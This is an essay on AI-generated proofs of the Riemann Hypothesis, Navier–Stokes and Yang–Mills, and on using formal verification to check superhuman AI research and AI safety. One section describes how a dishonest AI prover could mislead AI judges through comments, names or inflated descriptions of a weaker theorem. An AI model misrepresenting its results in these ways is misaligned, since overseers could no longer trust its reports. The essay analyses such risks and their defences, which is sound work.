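Supporters of the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics share Thurston's view of what mathematics is for. The declaration has its origins in a workshop held in the Netherlands in September 2025. By June 2026 more than 2,300 people had endorsed it, according to Leiden University (2026). Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* explains that the 11-page text warns that AI-generated proofs fit badly into the ways mathematicians develop, present and validate arguments, though it doesn't oppose AI in research. In Silicon Reckoner's list of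 the declaration's five threats, the first is that unreliable results could fill the publication system, because AI can write convincing proofs with errors that are very hard to spot.

Formal proof deals with much of that first threat, provided somebody has checked the formal statement. It does not address the second, that AI models use people's work without citing it. Peter Scholze, who asked the Lean community to check his proof, called the text "a wonderful declaration", according to Leiden University. He evidently sees no conflict between machine checking and human understanding.

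Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, argues that mathematics is largely about training mathematicians. A paper explains a result as well as certifying it, so a proof that only AI systems understand has limited value even if it is correct. Bachman, in the same document, objects to a passage that suggests accepting slower results to preserve these values. That trade-off is reasonable if people would eventually get the result, but he asks what happens if they never would, for example if the shortest proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had 10 billion lines. The declaration offers little guidance on that case.

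At 10 seconds a line, such a proof would take one person nearly 14,000 years to read. Some short theorems must have enormous shortest proofs. If a formula could give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement, a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this, so no such formula exists. Nobody knows whether any famous conjecture is among these theorems, but the Riemann Hypothesis no longer looks like a candidate, since its first proof was shortened by more than 99% in five days.

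At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals, according to Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The abstract of his October lecture in Caltech's *AIM Public Lecture Series* (2026) describes machines taking on more creative parts of mathematical work. In a March interview, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new link between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

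By that standard the proof may well contain what mathematicians hoped for, since it connects Stepanov's method to long chains of theta lifts. But mathematicians can't use this connection elsewhere until they have extracted it from the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas.

### Ways to recover the argument

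One way to understand a verified proof is to shorten it, as Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic did. They removed, for example, everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a question about the number systems that Kummer used for Fermat's Last Theorem. ITHome notes that Sernau's version has an open licence, so people can publish annotated copies, while Alpöge's release had none. A user called jychang was trying the same thing with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. He said he had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared.

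ITHome's estimate that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics has no sound basis, because it scales down a 250,000-page figure that Alpöge later called a joke. Shorter code isn't always easier to understand, since automatic procedures such as `omega` save space by hiding the reasoning. Sernau's readable version is four times as long as the compact one and comes with guides to its structure, although Claude wrote those too.

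Another way is to look for the few lemmas that carry the argument. Counting how often each lemma is used doesn't find them, because the most popular lemmas in any large proof are elementary facts such as a + b = b + a. It works better to cut the dependency graph at a lemma with a short statement, then prove the main theorem with that lemma as a hypothesis:

```lean
theorem rh_from_ceiling (h : PrimeCeiling) : RiemannHypothesis
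```

Here `PrimeCeiling` stands for some estimate about primes. If the kernel accepts a short proof of this theorem, the reader knows that everything above the cut follows from that one estimate and can study the two halves separately. The full library proves the estimate, so the hypothesis is only a reading aid and doesn't weaken the result.

Someone also has to explain the proof in prose. Kontorovich's failed attempt to do this with the Isabelle proof of the prime number theorem shows how hard it can be. AI systems make such attempts much faster, but they can describe code wrongly, and the kernel can't check English descriptions. A careful expositor links each claim to the Lean theorem that supports it. If no theorem matches, the expositor can state the claim in Lean and try to prove it from the library. This confirms individual claims, but people still have to judge whether the explanation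 chose the right ones.

AI companies could put more effort into making their proofs readable. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes someone who complained in October that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, and that an acquaintance had got a better version of one by asking Claude. The same person predicted that people would eventually read, understand and, if necessary, fix the proofs, but that this would take time.

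### How far people have got with the Riemann Hypothesis

The clearest outline is an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the proof into 14 components and links 107 declarations to their place in the code. The main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, so the atlas shows about one in 14,000. It uses a weighted count of primes,

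G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y, Λ(n) is the same weight as in the prime number theorem, and γ is Euler's constant. The terms after the sum remove its expected size, so G measures how far the primes stray from it. Each zero of the zeta function with real part β adds a wave to G whose height grows like y^β. If the hypothesis is true, every wave from a nontrivial zero grows only like √y. The argument then has three steps:

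1. **A ceiling.** The proof constructs positive combinations of sums like G that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout certain windows, from Y to Y^(3/2). Here ε can be any small positive number and Y can be as large as one likes.
2. **No zeros on the right.** Suppose a zero had real part 0.75. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling is x^0.59, and the zero's wave outgrows it by a factor of about x^0.16. In a late enough window the wave breaks through, which is a contradiction. No floor is needed, because a wave that falls far must also rise far. The full argument uses a Mellin transform, an integral that turns each wave into a separate pole, so other waves can't hide this one.
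3. **Reflection.** Nontrivial zeros come in mirror-image pairs around the critical line. With none to the right, there can be none to the left.

The last two steps are close to classical number theory. Naskręcki's project separated them from the rest of the proof, and two kernels verified that the hypothesis follows from the ceiling alone. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x theta lifts and several other advanced theories. For that step, the atlas mostly refers readers to the lines of code.

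Rubinstein wrote his explanatory draft with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, 164 pages long, appeared the day after Alpöge's release, and the second added about 100 pages a day later. Besides the inequality about prime powers, the deduction needs two estimates, which the draft proves from published theorems. The draft also works out the simplest case in full, lists the published results that the Lean code uses and records what remains to be written. The inequality is the hard part, and it still rests on the 13 unproved hypotheses, so the draft is more useful for identifying what needs to be explained than for explaining the proof.

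A third account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), looks the most like an ordinary paper. It gives a short derivation that starts from an average of a sum over inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. Among the numbers a + bi, for example, 3 stays prime, while 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). The average uses the sum's values at y only when y is a fourth power (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). This loses nothing essential, roughly because the gaps between fourth powers become small relative to the powers themselves. The wave from the lowest zero repeats each time y grows by about 56%, while the step from 100⁴ to 101⁴ is only about 4%. Holtz also rewrites the remaining arithmetic estimate in a simpler form, but doesn't derive the estimate.

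All these accounts leave the same part unexplained:

| Account | Date | What it gives the reader | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naskręcki's atlas | 20 November | The route, with links to the code | An explanation of the ceiling |
| Rubinstein's draft | 22 November | A deduction from one inequality, with one case in full | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Sernau's readable version | 25 November | The complete proof, with guides | A mathematician who has read it all |
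| Holtz's paper | 2 December | A short derivation from one average | The arithmetic bound |

For the general public, Dunn (2026) had Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 write *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive introduction that begins with a sum the reader can do by hand. It should help people who want to know what the theorem means, which number theorists already know.

The agreement between the specialist accounts is useful but weaker than it looks, because Rubinstein and Holtz both worked from Alpöge and Claude's proof, and Holtz also drew on Sernau's and Rubinstein's versions. They may all have inherited a way of dividing the argument that isn't the most natural one. Someone who understood the ceiling might find a proof with a different structure.

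### What journals could leave to the checker

After referees could not certify the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture, the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs. Referees would check the human part as usual, but for the computer part they would examine the authors' precautions against errors rather than check every line. With Lean, a journal could also have a machine check the logic of the human part.

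Spektrum reports that some formalizers aspire to have a proof checker confirm every result before publication. The Lean and Mathlib communities already had a test for the Riemann Hypothesis, because they took their four criteria from a Xena blog post published eight days before the release. Software can apply most of these criteria for a journal, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement is right. For sphere packing in dimension 8, a referee would read one short theorem and the definitions of a packing, its density and the E₈ packing, and leave the other 60,000 lines to the checker.

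Formalizing research papers is now affordable. Theo's seven papers cost an average of about $1,950 each at list prices. At that rate, formalizing the 419 OpenAI manuscripts whose main results have not been checked by computer would cost about $820,000. The actual cost could be quite different, since Theo took some earlier theorems as axioms and the manuscripts may be harder to formalize. The estimate also leaves out the work of the experts who would have to read 419 formal statements. For now, a journal that required formal proofs would put authors at a disadvantage if Mathlib lacks the basic definitions of their subject.

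Referees would still judge whether a result is new, whether the paper credits earlier work and whether the result matters. They would also have to compare the paper with the code. According to one preprint, OpenAI's written argument about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match its formal proof. Once a checker has established a theorem, the main thing left for the paper to provide is an explanation, so a gap in the written argument would be a better reason to reject the paper than before, even though the theorem is true.

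## Using formal proof to check superhuman research

If AI systems begin to do mathematics that no person could do, people will need a way to tell their correct results from their wrong ones. Formal proof might provide it. The argument has three premises:

1. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking one is mechanical.
2. The check works whether or not the prover is honest.
3. People can still read the statement and decide whether it is the one they wanted.

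If all three hold, people can accept a theorem from a system they don't trust, even one far more capable than they are. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro relied on this reasoning in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) and wanted to extend it from mathematics to software and machines. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published enough new mathematics to test the reasoning.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change:

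∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here ν measures viscosity, f is an outside force such as stirring, and the second equation means the fluid is incompressible. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official text lists four statements, and proving any one solves the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly, while under C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown.

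In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal model had proved statements C and D of the problem. In its solution, a smooth force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite.

Most of the difficulty is in keeping the force smooth. It is easy to pick a flow that breaks down and solve the equation for the force f that produces it, but that force normally becomes infinite too, so the model had to find a flow whose largest terms cancel. A formal statement that did not require a smooth force would be far easier to prove, so it helps that OpenAI used a statement that people had already written for the Formal Conjectures collection.

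According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the claim to the prize depends on whether a breakdown under an applied force satisfies the prize's formulation. It does, because statements C and D of the formulation explicitly allow a force. Whether an unforced fluid can break down is still open.

The result supports the first premise. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing some 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours, although OpenAI describes the model that found the proof as significantly more capable than Astra. A weaker system could therefore certify a stronger one's work. But writing a formal proof isn't mechanical, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the 17 hours went to writing and how much to checking.

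Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. Quanta Magazine was more careful. It said the check gave mathematicians confidence, but added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge then scrutinized the result and found the mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

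A Lean proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for a result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

### The 722 manuscripts

Cheap checking helps only with results that somebody has formalized, and most of the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October have no formal proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the company is sharing formalizations of "many" of the proofs. The published counts disagree:

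- Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) takes a figure of about 42% of the main results from the repository, which matches the 300 of 719 that The Indian Express reported.
- Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22%.
- Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

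The low figure may count families of related results rather than individual manuscripts. The manuscripts form 372 families, and 162 is 44% of 372. OpenAI has also promised to add formalizations over time.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error in one manuscript led to the withdrawal of two others that depended on it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) therefore had faults. Fakti reports that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Lean would not have accepted the argument with the sign error, so it would make sense to formalize first the manuscripts that others depend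 on.

#### How people are judging the rest

Andrew Sutherland, who also checked the Riemann Hypothesis code, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but expects some of the unformalized ones to contain errors, possibly serious. Readers disagree about the writing. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and its answer described the result as a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence, because a weaker model was judging a stronger one's work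 by reading it, and formal proof is meant to avoid relying on such judgments.

OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to publish. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the results. The group had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish the ones it used. Without the prompts, readers can't check whether the model answered the question it was asked.

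Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the number attempted as roughly 4,000, so if each family answers one problem, the model claimed success on about 9%. Knowing the failures helps readers estimate how often the model produces a convincing but wrong argument, which matters for an unformalized proof but not for one that the kernel has accepted.

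The release includes a claimed but unformalized proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, so since November mathematicians have had good reason to believe the statement even if OpenAI's argument is wrong.

Formalization could save experts a lot of time. noze points out that for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, a reader can check twelve Lean statements instead of 249 pages. If we guess that an expert needs half an hour to judge a formal statement and 20 hours to referee a manuscript, the 300 formalized results would take 150 hours to check and the other 419 would take 8,380, or more than four years of full-time work. A statement can take much longer than half an hour if it depends on unfamiliar definitions.

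### What a dishonest prover could still do

The second premise holds for the kernel itself, apart from soundness bugs, which people can fix and guard against by running other checkers.

The greater risk is in what people or AI judges read besides the proof. A prover chooses names, writes comments and describes what it has done, and any of these can mislead. Theo, the system from *Beyond the Library*, therefore deletes all comments from the Lean code before an AI judge sees it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues explain that the judge then compares the Lean statement with the original four times. Two comparisons use an English back-translation and two use the code itself, with different models in each pair. A final agent decides which reported differences are real, and one real difference is enough to reject the Lean statement.

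These precautions make it harder to mislead the judge, whether by accident or on purpose. But a model still makes the final decision, so judging statements depends on AI honesty, unlike checking proofs with the kernel.

A prover can also choose to prove a true statement that is less important than its description suggests. Only someone who compares the statement with its description can notice this.

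### When nobody can read the statement

The third premise works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs no new definitions, but it is much weaker for theorems about complicated objects. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists. To state such a theorem in Lean, someone must first define the theory and what it means for the theory to exist.

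OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. The committee first released the Lean code with an assessment, and later the manuscript. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims stated in words. He calls the assessments for two related theories "highly incomplete".

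Woit's main objection is about what "exists" means. Physicists approximate the theory on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations has a limit, much as every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence. But it shows little about the limit itself, which might be too simple to be interesting. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* quotes the official prize description, which excludes this kind of existence unless other techniques establish properties of the limit. It takes a specialist to decide whether the Lean theorem proves this kind of existence, though anyone can check Woit's reading of the prize description.

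AI-written definitions make this harder. Suppose a statement depends on 3,000 lines of them, divided into 300 definitions. At one minute a line, reading them takes 50 hours. If each definition has a 0.5% chance of an important mistake and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

With 12 definitions it would be 94%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and trying to prove the main theorem exposes some of them. But a mistake that makes the theorem easier may also let the proof go through.

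The evidence on AI-written research statements is discouraging. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, cite a benchmark of 178 research-level examples on which the best agent's statements compiled in 61.8% of cases but matched the intended meaning in only 11.2%. On a different benchmark, their own tool raised Claude Code's share of semantically correct results from 41.9% to 79.8%, which still leaves about one in five wrong.

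People don't always have to read every definition. For example, two short theorems are enough to confirm that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct, and developers could require an AI system to prove such theorems about each of its definitions. Theo does something similar, though less conclusive. For each new definition, an agent lists well-known properties that should hold, several agents write competing versions, and the system prefers versions for which it can prove more of the properties. Checking definitions this way works when experts agree on a short list of properties that determine the object, but many useful concepts have no such list.

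Often the only authority on what a statement means is the person who wrote it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that formalizes an author's own paper and asks the author questions whenever a statement has more than one sensible reading. On a statistics paper by its developers, the tool made 94 readings explicit and found that five of the seven results were false as printed. In one case permitted by the paper's assumptions, a formula for a treatment effect gave 3/2 when the correct value was 3/4. The developers accepted repairs that added the missing conditions. In another of their papers, 15 of 29 results needed revision.

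OpenAI's manuscripts have no human author who can answer such questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model posed those problems itself, readers can still judge whether a theorem is interesting, but they can't check its formal statement against what a human author meant.

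### Programs, physical systems and AI systems

The argument for using formal proofs because they are easy to check is more attractive if it also applies to claims outside pure mathematics. How far it applies there depends on how much of a claim can be stated formally.

#### A program meets its specification

A program is already a formal object, so this is close to mathematics. The difficulty is in writing the specification. This function is supposed to sort a list of numbers:

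```lean
def sortList (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sortList_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem is that the function's output is always in ascending order. It is true because the function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which counts as sorted. A proper specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

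Experience with verified software is encouraging. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) spent about six years of computer time testing CompCert, a compiler whose main stages come with a formal proof. They never found those stages producing wrong code, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. But Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

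#### A model predicts a physical system

Suppose a car travels at speed v. It takes τ seconds to react and then slows down at a constant rate b. It stops after vτ + v²/(2b) metres. In Lean, one can state that it never goes further than an obstacle at distance d if d is at least that large:

```lean
theorem stops_in_time (v b τ d t : ℝ) (hb : 0 < b)
    (h : v * τ + v ^ 2 / (2 * b) ≤ d) :
    v * τ + (v * t - b * t ^ 2 / 2) ≤ d := by
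  sorry
```

Here `t` is the time since the brakes came on. The proof is one line of algebra, because v²/(2b) − (vt − bt²/2) = (v − bt)²/(2b), which is never negative.

At 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and b = 8, the car stops within 35 metres. On a wet road b might be 4, and the car would need 60 metres. It would then hit an obstacle 40 metres away. The theorem would still be true, but its hypothesis `h` would be false. Lean cannot check `h` against the real road, so people have to measure b and τ and judge whether a constant b describes real brakes well enough.

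#### An AI system is safe to deploy

When a neural network drives the car, a simple program can override it and brake whenever the gap shrinks to the stopping distance plus a margin. Nobody can write a formal description of everything a good driver does, but engineers can prove that the car with this override keeps its distance in the model whatever the network does, so this guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the network. The second premise therefore applies to machines as well as proofs.

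But the guarantee covers only one kind of accident, so it would not stop the car from braking for no reason on a motorway. It also depends on sensors that may use neural networks. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. A company can measure how often testers get such advice, but the result may not hold for users who behave differently.

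| Claim | What a proof can establish | What people must measure | What people must assume or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program meets its specification | Every input gives an output that satisfies the specification | Whether the compiler and hardware behave as described | That the specification covers what users need |
| A model predicts a physical system | What follows from the equations | Quantities such as b and τ, and how well predictions fit | That the model leaves out nothing important |
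| An AI system is safe to deploy | Limits that hold whatever the AI does, within a model | Failure rates in tests, and the accuracy of sensors | What counts as harm, and that use will resemble the tests |

### Building AI safety on formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tegmark, proposes making the third row look more like the first. Its framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the car example, these are the braking equations, the rule that the car must not reach the obstacle, and a checker such as Lean's kernel.

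The certificate can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute guarantee, and each part of the proposal has weaker and stronger versions. AI would help build the models and find the proofs, while people would review the model and the specification. The proposal therefore relies on proofs being easy to check, and on people being able to understand what the verifier checked.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, so they can be no better than the model that connects the symbols to the world. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology that nobody can model in enough detail. Even a perfect proof about one machine would not show that the installed machine is the same one, so people would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

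Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the framework never promised certainty about the world. Its guarantees are relative to a model, as in other engineering. The model doesn't need to predict everything and can use deliberately pessimistic assumptions about what it leaves out.

The car example shows both the strength and the drawback of this reply. Engineers who don't know the state of the road can assume b = 3 everywhere, and the guarantee then holds on both wet and dry roads. But at 20 metres a second the car must keep a gap of about 77 metres instead of 35, and in heavy traffic it may hardly move. Pessimism is practical when the system is narrow and the dangerous outcomes are easy to describe, as for a car, a power grid or a chemical plant. For an assistant that talks to millions of people about anything, a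 model pessimistic enough to be safe might rule out nearly every answer. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose systems, which are the subject of the argument about superhuman research.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its first director. Progress has been uneven across the three parts. The formalizations of 2026 suggest that finding proofs is becoming much less of an obstacle. Writing specifications has improved much less, judging by how often agents still misstate research theorems, which at least have a correct version to compare with.

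*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a way to put an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm when the right world model is unknown. The method considers many hypotheses about the world and bases the limit on those that are cautious but still plausible given the evidence. Suppose a car at its current speed would stop before an obstacle on a dry road but hit it on a wet one, and the evidence makes a dry road 90% likely and a wet road 10% likely. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives a 10% chance of a crash. A guardrail that acts on the plausible worst case would treat the crash as certain and refuse to drive at that speed. The mathematical results assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered, so the limit may be wrong if the road is icy and no hypothesis includes ice.
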